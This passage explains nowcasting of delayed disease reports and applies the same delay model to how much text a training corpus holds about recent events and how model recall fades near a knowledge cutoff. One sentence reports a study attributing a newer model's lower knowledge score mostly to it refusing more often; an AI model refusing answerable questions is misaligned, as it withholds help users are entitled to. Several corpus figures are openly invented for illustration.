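Researchers can test a nowcast by making it from only the data available on a past date, then comparing it with the counts once the remaining reports are in. Bastos and colleagues did this for dengue, a mosquito-borne fever, in Rio de Janeiro. Fewer than half of the city's cases were in the system within one week, and fewer than three-quarters within four. In mid-April 2012, the reports received by then showed cases falling, although the outbreak had not yet peaked. The nowcast correctly showed an outbreak, but some of the true counts for the preceding weeks were outside its 95% intervals. In weekly nowcasts through late June, most of the true counts were within the intervals.

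The same team also nowcast severe respiratory illness in the Brazilian state of Paraná. At the end of week 14 of 2017, the official database held 59 cases for week 13, below the epidemic threshold of 64.6. The nowcast indicated that the state had probably reached the threshold. The final count for week 13 was 71, but the official figure did not pass the threshold until the end of week 16, two weeks after the nowcast. One correct warning doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

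Kline and colleagues measured how often rises in Covid-19 cases were missed or falsely flagged in Ohio. For four dates in the summer of 2020, they examined which counties had seen a real rise over the previous three weeks. The state's indicator, based on a seven-day average of uncorrected counts, flagged only 20% of the counties with a real rise and 4% of those without one. The nowcasting model gave each county a probability of a rise. Flagging every county with a probability above 50% caught 83% of the real rises but also flagged 40% of the other counties. With a cutoff of 70%, the figures were 46% and 7%. Correcting for delays helped detect many more of the rises, but officials still had to choose between missed rises and false alarms.

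The longest test, in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), covers 989 weeks of dengue in Puerto Rico, from 1991 to 2010, and 170 weeks of influenza-like illness in the United States. It compares the paper's method, NobBS, with an older one by Höhle and an der Heiden that does not link neighboring weeks. The dengue figures below cover only weeks with at least one report in the first week, because the older method could not make predictions for the others. The error is relative to the true number of cases.

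| Disease | Share reported in the same week | Method | Relative error | True count inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 4% | NobBS | 0.46 | 85% |
| Dengue | 4% | Höhle and an der Heiden | 1.24 | 90% |
| Influenza-like illness | 82% | NobBS | 0.07 | 100% |
| Influenza-like illness | 82% | Höhle and an der Heiden | 0.06 | 0% |

Both methods did far better for influenza-like illness, where most reports arrived immediately. For dengue, smoothing over weeks cut the error by more than half. Intervals need to be tested separately from estimates. For influenza-like illness, the older method's estimates were slightly closer to the truth, but its intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true count. NobBS's intervals always contained it, so they were wider than 95% intervals should be. NobBS's developers ran the comparison and chose the settings for both methods.

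*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the intended 95%, with 94% of the true daily counts falling inside the best models' intervals, both for the date of the test sample and for the date of first symptoms. However, the score for first symptoms leaves out June 2022, when the model performed poorly. Before June, health teams had recorded the date of first symptoms for more than 90% of patients, but they made the questionnaire optional as cases multiplied, and by mid-July the share had fallen to around 50%. The model, which corrects for dates that are reported late but not for dates that are never reported, first overestimated the number of cases with a recorded date and later underestimated it.

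In *Gaussian Process Nowcasting*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2021) tested a more flexible kind of model on Covid-19 deaths in Brazil. They made nowcasts for nine weekly dates in October and November 2020 and compared them with the figures available the following May. Their most flexible models were about as accurate as NobBS, and two simpler ones were worse. In late November, the uncorrected deaths implied that each infected person was infecting fewer than one other, so the epidemic was shrinking, but both the nowcast and the later figures implied that it was growing.

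Hawryluk and colleagues also asked 36 epidemiologists to estimate the true number of deaths on two days from the incomplete data. For October 8, the experts' median estimate was off by 55 deaths and the model's by 13. For November 19, when reported deaths were falling and actual deaths were rising, the errors were 73 and 72. Two days are too few to rank the model against the experts, but the experts' uncertainty ranges show that even people who know about reporting delays tend to be too sure of their corrections. Only 36% of the ranges contained the true value for the first day and 50% for the second.

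### Where nowcasts fail

A sudden change in delays can cause errors in any of these methods. Suppose the health department in the example hires more staff in week C, so that 70% of reports arrive in the week of illness instead of 50%. The true total would be about 79 (55 divided by 0.7), but the chain ladder would still give 110. A faster office and a larger outbreak can produce the same count in the first column, because that count depends only on the product of λ(t) and f(0).

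Reporting delays became shorter during a large outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany in 2011, after health authorities asked local offices on May 23 to pass on suspected cases of a severe complication directly, without the usual quality checks. Höhle and an der Heiden later scored several methods on 330 nowcasts of hospital admissions each. For the most recent days, a method that ignored truncation did better than one that corrected for it and assumed constant delays. Ignoring truncation gives too much weight to short delays, and this error happened to match the real shortening of delays. In simulated data with constant delays, the corrected method did better throughout.

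The model with the best average score allowed for a change in delays on May 23 and smoothed the daily totals. It scored 1.39 on a measure of the distance between the predicted range and the true count, where lower is better. The constant-delay version scored 1.77, and Lawless's formula with its bell-curve margin scored 15.23. But the researchers knew when the reporting rules had changed and built that date into the model. Overton and colleagues also adjusted for a change they knew about. English laboratories added a day of processing at the end of June 2022, so the team added a day to the delays in its older data. For sample dates, this and a similar adjustment for weekends raised the share of true counts inside the 95% interval from 91% to 94%.

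Analysts without such information can estimate delays from a moving window of recent data. A short window adapts faster but contains fewer reports and can't show long delays, so the best length depends on the reporting system. In New York City, where half the reports arrived within two days, a two-week window worked better than a three-week one. For dengue in Puerto Rico, McGough and colleagues used about two years.

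The newest dates are the hardest to estimate, even when delays are stable. Puerto Rico averaged 48 dengue cases a week, but only 4% of cases, or about two, were reported by the end of the same week. With F at 0.04, one report more or less changes Lawless's estimate by 25 cases, about half of a typical week's total. Höhle and an der Heiden left the three most recent days out of their nowcasts because these were "too dominated by chance to be communicable". Kline and colleagues treated the last day's count as missing and predicted it from the days before. Smoothing also helps by relying on earlier dates, but it is least reliable when the trend is changing. Early in the German outbreak, the most elaborate model projected the trend too far.

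Finally, the analyst has to choose a maximum delay. Kline and colleagues chose 30 days, by which time Ohio had received 98% of its reports. In Germany, Höhle and an der Heiden chose 15 days and counted the cases that took longer, about 12% of the total, as having a delay of exactly 15 days. Lison and colleagues warn against this. For old dates, the 15-day count then includes all the later reports, but for a date exactly 15 days ago, it includes only the reports that took 15 days, and the model treats both counts as complete. They advise choosing a long maximum and dropping the few cases beyond it.

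A longer maximum delay isn't always better. For one of Overton and colleagues' mpox models, raising the maximum from 30 to 60 days nearly eliminated a tendency to underestimate cases by date of first symptoms. For a more flexible model, they judged 30 days better overall. The maximum also determined how much past data the model used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maximum delay.

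If the maximum delay is set too short but delays are stable, and the analyst drops the later reports, every total is too low by the same proportion. In the example with one report in five missing, the estimates for weeks A, B and C would all be 20% too low, but week B would still correctly appear to have 20% more cases than week A. A nowcast can therefore get the trend right even when its totals are too low. The shortfall is small when nearly all reports arrive within a few weeks, but it could be large for text about an event, which people may keep writing for years.

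## A delay model for the text in a training corpus

The reporting triangle for disease cases also describes a training corpus if documents take the place of case reports. Events of date t eventually attract L(t) documents, counted up to a fixed horizon, and a share F(T − t) of them exists when the data end at T. The expected number in the corpus is therefore

N(t) = L(t) × F(T − t)

Dividing a count by F gives an estimate of the eventual volume, as in Lawless's formula for late reports. Suppose a corpus holds 30 documents about a minor flood, and 20% of the eventual text about such floods normally exists that long after the event. The flood will probably end up with about 150 documents. This estimate helps distinguish an obscure event from a recent one, but it doesn't change what a model could have learned, because the corpus still contains only 30 documents.

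Nobody seems to have published a fit of this formula to a training corpus. Its parts are well established, but combining them for this purpose is an extrapolation, and most of the numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. The closest published work concerns databases of events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts counts of media-reported AI incidents for late reports. The 75 self-driving car incidents in its data had an average reporting delay of 170 days. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) measures how long battles, protests and other conflict events in Africa take to enter a widely used database. Unlike a corpus, these databases record each event only once.

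### Why an apparent cutoff comes too early

Suppose that the events of every month eventually attract 1,000 documents, and that

F(a) = 1 − exp(−a/12)

with the age a in months. In this invented example, documents appear an average of 12 months after the event, and about 8% of the documents still to come appear each month.

| Age of the events at the data end | Share written, F | Documents if L is constant | Documents if L grows 20% a year |
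|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 80 | 79 |
| 3 months | 22% | 221 | 211 |
| 6 months | 39% | 393 | 359 |
| 12 months | 63% | 632 | 527 |
| 24 months | 86% | 865 | 600 |
| 36 months | 95% | 950 | 550 |
| 60 months | 99% | 993 | 399 |

With a constant L, the counts level off at 1,000 for old events and fall steadily toward the data end. An observer who doesn't know T might place the cutoff where the count drops to half that level. F reaches 50% at an age of 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 months, so the observer's date is 8.3 months too early.

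In general, the error is the age at which F reaches the observer's threshold. A threshold of 10% of the plateau gives an error of 1.3 months, and a threshold of 90% gives almost 28 months. Two people could examine the same corpus and disagree by more than two years just because they chose different thresholds. A larger corpus wouldn't reduce the error, because multiplying every count by a thousand doesn't change the age at which the counts reach a given fraction of their plateau.

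The error also depends on which text the observer counts. In the curve that West and colleagues fitted to news about people who had died, half of the first year's burst appears within three days, but half of all the first year's mentions take more than four months to appear. The same 50% rule could therefore give an error of a few days or several months.

A threshold near zero could place the cutoff after the end of the data, because a corpus contains wrongly dated pages and announcements of events that haven't happened yet. Without such text, a very low threshold would seem best, since the last month with any text should be close to T.

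### The effect of growth

The last column of the table assumes that L grows by 20% a year and reaches 1,000 for the newest events. Recent months then have more text coming to them, but less of it has arrived. With g for the monthly growth rate, ln(1.2)/12 or about 0.015, the count at age a is

N = 1,000 × exp(−ga) × (1 − exp(−a/12))

This count is largest at a = 12 × ln(1 + 1/(12g)), or about 22 months, so the best-covered month is almost two years before the data end, even though the eventual volume of text has been growing. If L doubled every year, the peak would still be nearly 11 months before the end. The peak is also hard to locate in noisy data, because the count stays within about 13% of its maximum for ages between one and three years.

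Growth makes the threshold error smaller in this example. An observer who looks for half of the highest count would be 4.7 months too early instead of 8.3, because the highest count is only about 600.

The peak lies at the age where the total text about an event is growing at the same percentage rate as L. If new text about an event arrives ever more slowly over time, that age is at most 1/g, whatever the exact shape of F. If L grows 20% a year, the limit is 5.5 years.

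Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the most common year in OLMo 2's first-stage data is 2008, fifteen years before the data end. Under the formula, slow accumulation alone could produce such an early peak only if L had grown by less than 7% a year. That is possible, but the choice of documents is a more likely cause. Fitting the formula to raw counts of years would attribute the whole gap to delay.

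### Why one undated snapshot is not enough

Suppose an observer sorts the documents in a corpus by the date of the event they describe, but doesn't know when anyone wrote them. The counts turn out to be those in the constant-L column. Constant volume explains them, but so does a volume that grows by 20% a year, combined with text that arrives more slowly:

| Age | Documents in the corpus | Eventual volume if constant | Share written | Eventual volume if growing | Share written |
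|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 1,000 | 8% | 2,434 | 3% |
| 12 months | 632 | 1,000 | 63% | 2,060 | 31% |
| 24 months | 865 | 1,000 | 86% | 1,716 | 50% |
| 60 months | 993 | 1,000 | 99% | 993 | 100% |

Both explanations match the counts exactly at every age up to five years, but last month's events will end up with 1,000 documents under the first and more than 2,400 under the second. A third possibility is that all text appears immediately and recent events were less interesting. More documents wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the counts depend only on the product of L and F. Multiplying L at each age by some factor and dividing F by the same factor gives another explanation that fits equally well, as long as F never decreases with age or exceeds 100%.

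The dates on which people wrote the documents can settle whether L is constant or growing. Among existing documents about events that are 24 months old, 73% date from the first year after the event if L is constant (63% divided by 86%), and 61% do if L is growing. L cancels in each fraction because the numerator and denominator concern the same events. The truncated likelihood for disease reports uses the same cancellation.

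### Estimating F from document dates

If every document has a reliable date, a single snapshot contains a reporting triangle, which an analyst can complete with the chain ladder or a Bayesian model.

Web pages disappear over time, which complicates the delay model. The first reports of a 2015 event have had more than ten years to disappear, while a retrospective from last year is probably still online. If the corpus comes only from recent crawls, text about old events will therefore seem to have arrived later than it did. Older crawls contain some of the missing pages.

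We can also measure delays backward by taking the documents written in one month and recording how old the events in them are. Truncation doesn't affect these backward delays, since every event a document mentions has already happened. Patents are a good example because each one lists the earlier patents it cites. According to *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*, half of all citations go to patents at least 10 years older than the citing one, and a quarter go to patents at least 20 years older.

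But growth in L shortens backward delays, because recent events attract more text than older ones did and so documents mention them more often. In the earlier example, with a 12-month average delay and 20% growth, the average backward delay would be only about 10 months. *The NBER Patent Citation Data File* reports that the average backward delay fell from 16.4 years for patents granted in 1983–85 to 14.1 years for those granted in 1997–99. It warns that the cause could simply be faster patenting, which lowered the average age of the patents available to cite.

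The number of documents about an event may depend on when the event happened, how long ago that was, and how much people are writing in general at the time. Even when every document has a date, the data cannot fully separate these three effects, for reasons explained in *Identifying the Age Profile of Patent Citations* (Mehta, Rysman and Simcoe, 2008). An event's age is the date of writing minus the event date, so any two of these determine the third. If people write 20% more every year about everything, the document counts look the same as if newer events were more important and interest in each event faded more slowly.

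This doesn't matter for estimating N and L as long as the growth stays steady, because we only need to predict how many documents are still to come, not why they will appear. If growth changes, for instance because machine-written pages multiply, F changes too, and past delays become a poor guide to future ones.

Mehta and colleagues found a partial way around the problem. Most citations to a patent come only after the patent office grants it, and the office takes longer over some applications than others. Patents filed in the same year can therefore have different ages, measured from the grant, in a given later year. Assuming that the length of the examination does not itself affect citations, they estimated that citations peak one year after the grant. The standard approach, which assumes a particular curve, had put the peak four years after the application. A similar method might work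 for events that become public after varying delays, such as data breaches that companies disclose weeks or years later.

### Estimating F from repeated snapshots

An analyst who doesn't trust document dates can instead save copies of a collection at regular intervals and note when each document first appears. Razakason and colleagues did this with the conflict database, which they downloaded every Sunday from June 30, 2024 to June 1, 2025. The first download listed 445 events for the week of June 17, and by December 24 the database listed 870 for that week. They needed the copies because the database replaces a record's timestamp whenever someone changes the record, which erases the date the event was first listed.

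About 84% of events were in the database after 20 weeks and about 90% after 100 weeks. Much of the later growth came from bulk uploads, in which the database's staff added many old events for one country on a single day. The researchers removed these uploads and analyzed only the first 20 weeks. A training corpus can also have bulk uploads. If a developer licenses a newspaper's archive, twenty years of articles may enter the corpus on the same day, although reporters wrote most of them soon after the events. An analyst should use the articles' publication dates rather than the date they entered the corpus.

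Monthly crawls could serve as the snapshots for the web. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes a collection of English text from Common Crawl, divided by month and running to July 2024. Its developers removed duplicates within each month but not between months, so an unchanged page can appear again every time the crawler fetches it. An analyst would have to keep only its first appearance. This takes care because a page may match last month's copy except for one new sentence about a recent event, which is partly why the developers kept duplicates across months.

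The monthly crawls in this collection also range from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One month may have five times as much text about an earthquake as another only because its crawl was bigger. Dividing by crawl size corrects for this, but it also removes any real growth in the amount of writing.

Wikipedia is easier to work with because it keeps old versions of its articles, so an analyst can collect monthly copies long afterward, as Cheng and colleagues did. The analyst could then record the month in which each article first mentions an event. Relying on publication dates would miss many of these mentions, since an article created in 2005 can gain a sentence about an event from 2025.

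Overton and colleagues had the same problem with mpox records. Health teams often added the date of a patient's first symptoms after they had reported the case, so the actual delay was about two days longer than the recorded dates suggested, and the team added two days to correct for this. For web pages the error could be years and vary a lot from page to page. Wikipedia's edit histories avoid this error, but its editors respond to major events unusually fast, so an F estimated from Wikipedia would probably make the rest of the web look more complete than it is.

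### Matching documents to events

All these methods require deciding which events a document mentions and when they happened. A language model can now do much of this work. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to extract disasters from 10,000 documents on a United Nations website about disaster risk. The model found 3,572 records of events in 1,913 documents, including 40 in one document. Each record is a mention of a disaster, so several records can refer to the same one.

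The collection shows how much the dates of documents and events can differ. Of the documents with a known publication year, 73% came from 2010 to 2021, but only 45% of the dated event records were about those years. The collection has 67 documents known to be published before 2000, but 778 records of disasters before that year. The website specializes in lessons from past disasters, so the delay between an event and a document about it is probably much longer there than in news.

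The researchers compared GPT-5's output with human annotations of 171 documents that described events. It scored 91.4 out of 100 for the years of the events, on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong years. Two problems could still bias F by making text seem to arrive faster than it does. First, in some records the only date was the publication year, which could mean either that the report was prompt or that the model had used the publication date for the event. Each such mistake adds a false delay of zero. Second, the system read only the first 12,000 characters of each document. Reports often describe old disasters in case studies and annexes near the end, so this limit probably removed some of the longest delays.

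Dating recent news is easier. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compared 50 event dates assigned by an AI system with a human's, and 47 matched exactly. The other three were off by one or two days. In one case, the system traced a February 18 news article about drug costs to the medical study behind it and corrected the event date to February 14.

Documents often have no date. Andreozzi and colleagues had no publication year for 36% of theirs, even though the documents came from a curated website. The text usually doesn't reveal the date either. In the Wikipedia copies that *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) used for training, fewer than 2.5% of articles mentioned the year of the copy. A crawl date shows only that a page is no newer than the crawl. Forum posts are more likely than newspaper articles to lack a clear date, and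 if undated pages have different delays from dated ones, leaving them out gives the wrong F.

Cheng and colleagues matched copies of Wikipedia articles to dated versions, and their method works for some of these pages. They accepted a match if the differences were less than 20% of the copy's length. But the method requires a dated original, which most web pages don't have.

### Copies and sources

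Whether copies should count depends on the purpose. A reprinted article adds to a model's exposure to a fact, so N should include it. But an analyst studying how fast people write about events should count it once. Confusing these two counts can produce a false delay. A page about an event from three years ago may have been in 36 monthly crawls, while a page about last month's event has been in one. If a developer combines the crawls without removing repeats, there will seem to be far more text about the older event, even if nobody wrote anything more about it.

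A corpus also combines sources with different delays and end dates, and developers repeat some sources more than others. A fuller version of the formula adds them up:

N(t) = sum over sources s of w(s) × L(s, t) × F(s, T(s) − t)

Here w(s) is the number of times the developer repeats source s, and T(s) is the date s ends. Anthropic says that the public web text for Claude Opus 4.5 ends in May 2025 and the training data as a whole ends in August. Suppose an event at the end of April will eventually have 900 web documents, with the same F as before. By the end of May, 72 of them would exist. Using August as the end date for the web text would give 255, more than three times the correct number.

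Differences in speed also change the mix of text a corpus contains about recent events. If a company publishes 100 statements about a merger immediately and others write 900 articles at the usual pace, the company's statements make up 58% of the text after a month but 10% once all the articles are out. Similarly, companies cite their own patents sooner than other people's, so the share of self-citations seems to rise steeply in the last few years of *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*. An overall F can't correct for this, so each kind of text needs its own.

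### Long tails and changing attention

The exponential curve in the example is convenient because the text eventually runs out. The share still to come falls by 63% between 12 and 24 months. In West and colleagues' formula for deaths, the burst fades much more slowly, and doubling the age removes only about a fifth of what remains of the burst. The constant background never runs out, so F depends heavily on the chosen horizon.

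Suppose an event attracts a burst of 500 documents in its first six months and also 10 documents in every month from the start. After six months there are 560:

| Horizon | Eventual volume | Share written after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 620 | 90% |
| 5 years | 1,100 | 51% |
| 20 years | 2,900 | 19% |

None of these shares is more correct than the others, but a long horizon has a practical drawback. To learn how much text arrives in the fifth year, an analyst needs events at least five years old, and the web has changed since people began writing about those events.

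The available corpora have changed considerably over the years. Thomas and colleagues converted documents into lists of numbers that represent their content and averaged them by year. Within a single corpus, the average shifted over time by about as much as the averages of two different corpora, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, differed in 2013. This shift casts doubt on using one F for every year, although it doesn't measure delays.

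Delays also depend on the event. In the conflict data, events with more deaths appeared sooner, while those in countries with tighter political control and less access to information tended to appear later. In the first ten weeks, explosions and other remote attacks took longer to appear than battles and protests. If text about events follows the same pattern, an F based mostly on famous events will overstate how complete the coverage of obscure ones is. Suppose that 50% of the text exists according to the pooled F, but the true figure for small local events is 20%. An analyst who finds 10 documents about such an event would estimate an eventual total of 20 instead of 50. Bastos and colleagues allowed delays to differ between regions while sharing information among them, and a model for text could do the same for countries and kinds of events.

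Even a good F describes only the average event. Dividing by it underestimates the total for the rare accident that leads to a famous trial years later, so the formula is more reliable for all the accidents of a given month together than for any one of them. Ai2 has made OLMo's training data public, so researchers could make a first estimate of F by comparing the text in that corpus about the events of 2023 with what people have written about them since.

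## How the amount of text becomes knowledge

The delay formula gives N, the number of documents about an event in a corpus. How much a model learns from them depends on its recall curve, which is the probability that it correctly answers a question about a fact as a function of its exposure to that fact. Exposure is the number of training documents that state or mention the fact.

### How recall rises with exposure

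Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of this curve in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents in its training data and more than 55% of questions with about 10,000.

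Two checks suggest that models do worse on questions about rare facts because they saw few relevant documents, not simply because the questions are harder. On a second set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on all of C4 and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents.

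Exposure is hard to count. Counting relevant documents can overstate it. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents they had counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that searching a corpus for exact sentences gives only a minimum count, because the search misses reprints with different punctuation. According to *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it also misses passages that express the same knowledge in other words.

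Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, avoided the counting problem by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of 20,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, an employer and four other attributes, and mixed them into web text so that each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Models trained on this mixture rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. The models had only about 40 million parameters, and every biography stated all six facts outright, so a large model trained on news could need a quite different number of exposures.

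Lu and Zhang's curve is much steeper than Kandpal and colleagues'. Accuracy rose about 60 points over a tenfold increase in exposure in the first, but only about 10 points per tenfold increase in the second. One likely reason is that trivia questions vary in difficulty. If a model needs 10 documents to learn one fact and 10,000 to learn another, the curve for each fact can be steep while their average rises slowly over the whole range.

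The training method also changes the curve. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary training with a method that uses fewer computing resources by rounding numbers to 4 bits. On the mixture with web text, both kinds of model predicted held-out text almost equally well, but the 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall.

### Model size and access to rare facts

Larger models learn more from the same text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 open models, they fitted the formula

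quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation in quality. S is only a rough measure of exposure, because a topic with more papers also has more papers to remember.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested the effect of model size with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The harder questions cover facts such as when a little-known institution was founded or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no clear improvement over time among models of the same size. A larger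 model therefore probably needs fewer documents to learn a recent fact, and its knowledge should reach closer to the end of its training data. A newer model of the same size may have no such advantage, even though its training data end later.

A model may have stored a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates the facts a model has stored from those it can produce on demand, and finds that recent models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling the rare ones. Models can also score lower because they decline to answer. In Li's test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, a gap Li attributes mostly to the newer model refusing more often. Similarly, if the training data contains little text about recent events, a model could store facts about them that it can recognize but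 doesn't produce unprompted.

### New words near the cutoff

New words are a convenient test of recent knowledge, because researchers can search for a word's first use and ask any model to define it. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated each by its earliest known use, and tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. In the main test of recall, a model is given only the word and must define it in one sentence. A model from another developer then compares the answer with a reference definition. These automatic grades matched a human's in 89% of a sample on whether a definition was fully correct.

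The 13 proprietary models defined an average of 34.7% of the words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of those from after. Kim and colleagues followed five of the models year by year and found that each defined only 13 to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. The decline begins much earlier, as the results for words from a series of annual Korean reports on new words show:

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 words | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
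|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | 67% | 51% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 75% | 65% | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jan 2026 | 59% | 40% | 42% | 35% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Feb 2026 | 71% | 60% | 62% | 46% | 41% |

Some of this decline probably comes from the words themselves. Accuracy drops by 30 points between the 2020 and 2024 words for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 36 points for GPT-5, whose cutoff is 17 months earlier. If only the words' age mattered, the later cutoff should make the decline much gentler, because the 2024 words would have had more time to spread. All four models also do worse on the 2023 words than on the 2022 words, which suggests that the 2023 words are harder or less common.

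Kim and colleagues also counted how many documents in their own collection mention each word up to a model's cutoff year. The median was 6 documents for words up to a year old at the cutoff, 7 for words two to four years old, and 14 for words at least five years old. They then pooled five recent models and estimated the effects of mentions and age together. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each log-unit of mentions and by 3.5 points for each year of age. If the logarithm is natural, a log-unit is a 2.7-fold increase, and going from 6 mentions to 14 adds about 5 points. Being five years older adds 17.5 points.

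This age effect could mean that time matters in a way that the number of documents doesn't capture. Older words appear in more kinds of text, including dictionaries and articles that explain them. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it phrased in several ways, and repeating one phrasing was not enough. Fifty newspapers printing the same agency report may therefore teach a model less than fifty separately written articles would.

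Missing mentions could also explain the effect. The count covers 12.8 million documents that Kim and colleagues collected, which stand in for the models' training data. Most of this collection ends in 2024, and its messenger chats and video comments end in 2021, while some of the models have cutoffs in 2026. The count therefore misses much of the text about the newest words. Even for older words, a word's age may help predict how often it appears in the real training data. The pooled models also have fairly similar cutoffs, so the older words are mostly the same for every model. As a result, the fit can't fully separate the effect of age from differences between the words of 2020 and those of 2025.

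The figure of 13 to 30% for the cutoff year also needs careful reading, because it includes words that appeared after a model's training data ended. Kim and colleagues date most words only to a year, and for a model with a January cutoff, nearly the whole year is after the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5 defined 12.6% of the words from its cutoff year, barely more than the 11.2% for words from after its cutoff. GPT-5, with a September cutoff, defined 29.9% and 21.2% respectively.

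Models can define some words they have never seen by working out the meaning from the parts. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the words from after their cutoff year that had a transparent meaning, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones. A score of 13% for the cutoff year may therefore reflect almost no knowledge of that year's words. Kim and colleagues also estimate that their search finds a word's first use about half a year late on average, so some words dated to the cutoff year were already in use before it, which could raise the score further.

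### Delay and recall together

The delay formula and a recall curve together show how knowledge should fade before the data end. Suppose that a model's recall of a fact is

recall = N / (N + 200)

so that it answers correctly half the time when the corpus has 200 documents about the fact. The number 200 is invented, but the shape is plausible. Against the logarithm of N it is the same logistic curve that Smith and colleagues used, and it rises from 20% to 80% between 50 and 800 documents, a slightly gentler climb than the one in Lu and Zhang's experiment. With the earlier example of 1,000 eventual documents that appear an average of 12 months after the event, the results are:

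| Age at the data end | Documents in the corpus | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 29% |
| 3 months | 221 | 53% |
| 6 months | 393 | 66% |
| 12 months | 632 | 76% |
| 24 months | 865 | 81% |

Recall levels off at 83% for old events. As events get more recent, recall falls later than the number of documents does, because the first few hundred documents add the most to recall. The number of documents falls to half its plateau 8.3 months before the data end, while recall falls to half its plateau less than two months before. A test of what a model knows should therefore give a later cutoff date than a count of the text it learned from.

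The date also depends on how much people write about the subject. The next table shows how many months before the data end recall falls to 25%, 50% or 75%:

| Eventual documents | 25% recall | 50% recall | 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 8.3 | never reached |
| 50 | never reached | never reached | never reached |

With a threshold of 50%, the same model has an effective cutoff a week before T for the most heavily covered events and more than eight months before T for events with 400 documents. It has no effective cutoff for events with 50 documents, because recall never exceeds 20%, even for old events. An effective cutoff therefore depends on the topic and the threshold, and a single date for a whole model is an average over the questions the tester chose. For obscure topics, a low score on last spring's events is weak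 evidence that the training data ends before then, unless the model does better on similar events from several years earlier.

These dates are sensitive to the recall curve. If the model needed 300 documents instead of 200 for 50% recall, the 50% point for events with 1,000 documents would move from 2.7 to 4.3 months before the data end. Lu and Zhang measured an increase of about this size for 4-bit training. The steepness of the curve matters even more. An event 1 month before the data end has about one-eleventh as many documents as a similar event 24 months before it. In the table, this difference lowers recall by 52 points, but at the rate Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia questions, accuracy would fall by only about 10 points. A test that mixes easy and hard questions could therefore show a gentle decline even if the model's knowledge of each fact fades quickly.

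### Facts that replace older ones

The formula assumes that no older text contradicts a fact, but older text can outweigh newer text, as in the earlier example of a change of prime minister. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 documents placing a town in its old province, and the town moves to another province six months before the data end. If 1,000 documents will eventually mention the new province, 393 of them exist when the data end. The formula would give 66% recall if no older text contradicted them, but here they make up only 7% of the text about which province the town is in. Even all 1,000 would make up only 17%, so a model trained on later data may still give the old province.

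An administrative reform in Vietnam replaced thousands of facts in this way on July 1, 2025. It reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and urban wards with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) turned the official tables into 7,995 questions with a known answer for the period after the reform. Where the answer had changed, they nearly always recorded the old one too, so they could tell outdated answers from other mistakes.

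The questions also cover places that the reform didn't change. Each question about a ward (the study's term for all units at the lowest level) falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the province changed and whether the ward did. Seven small models that didn't know of the reform correctly answered 73 to 91% of the questions where neither had changed. Where both had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly, and 88 to 95% of their answers matched the old map. The questions named the old units, so the models may have copied some of these answers from the question.

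In a separate test, Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province an old ward belongs to, using wards whose province had merged into one with a different name. They asked about each ward in three ways. The first was a plain question, the second began with a date ("as of" a given month after the reform), and the third mentioned the 2025 reorganization. They counted a model as knowing the reform if its answers to the third question gave only the new province for at least half of the wards.

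Of the 20 models that passed, 14 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the wards on the plain question. Adding only a date raised the score to 100% for six of the 20, so those six had learned the change but weren't using it by default. The date helped others less. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, gave the new province for 20% of the wards with the date and 78% when the question mentioned the reorganization.

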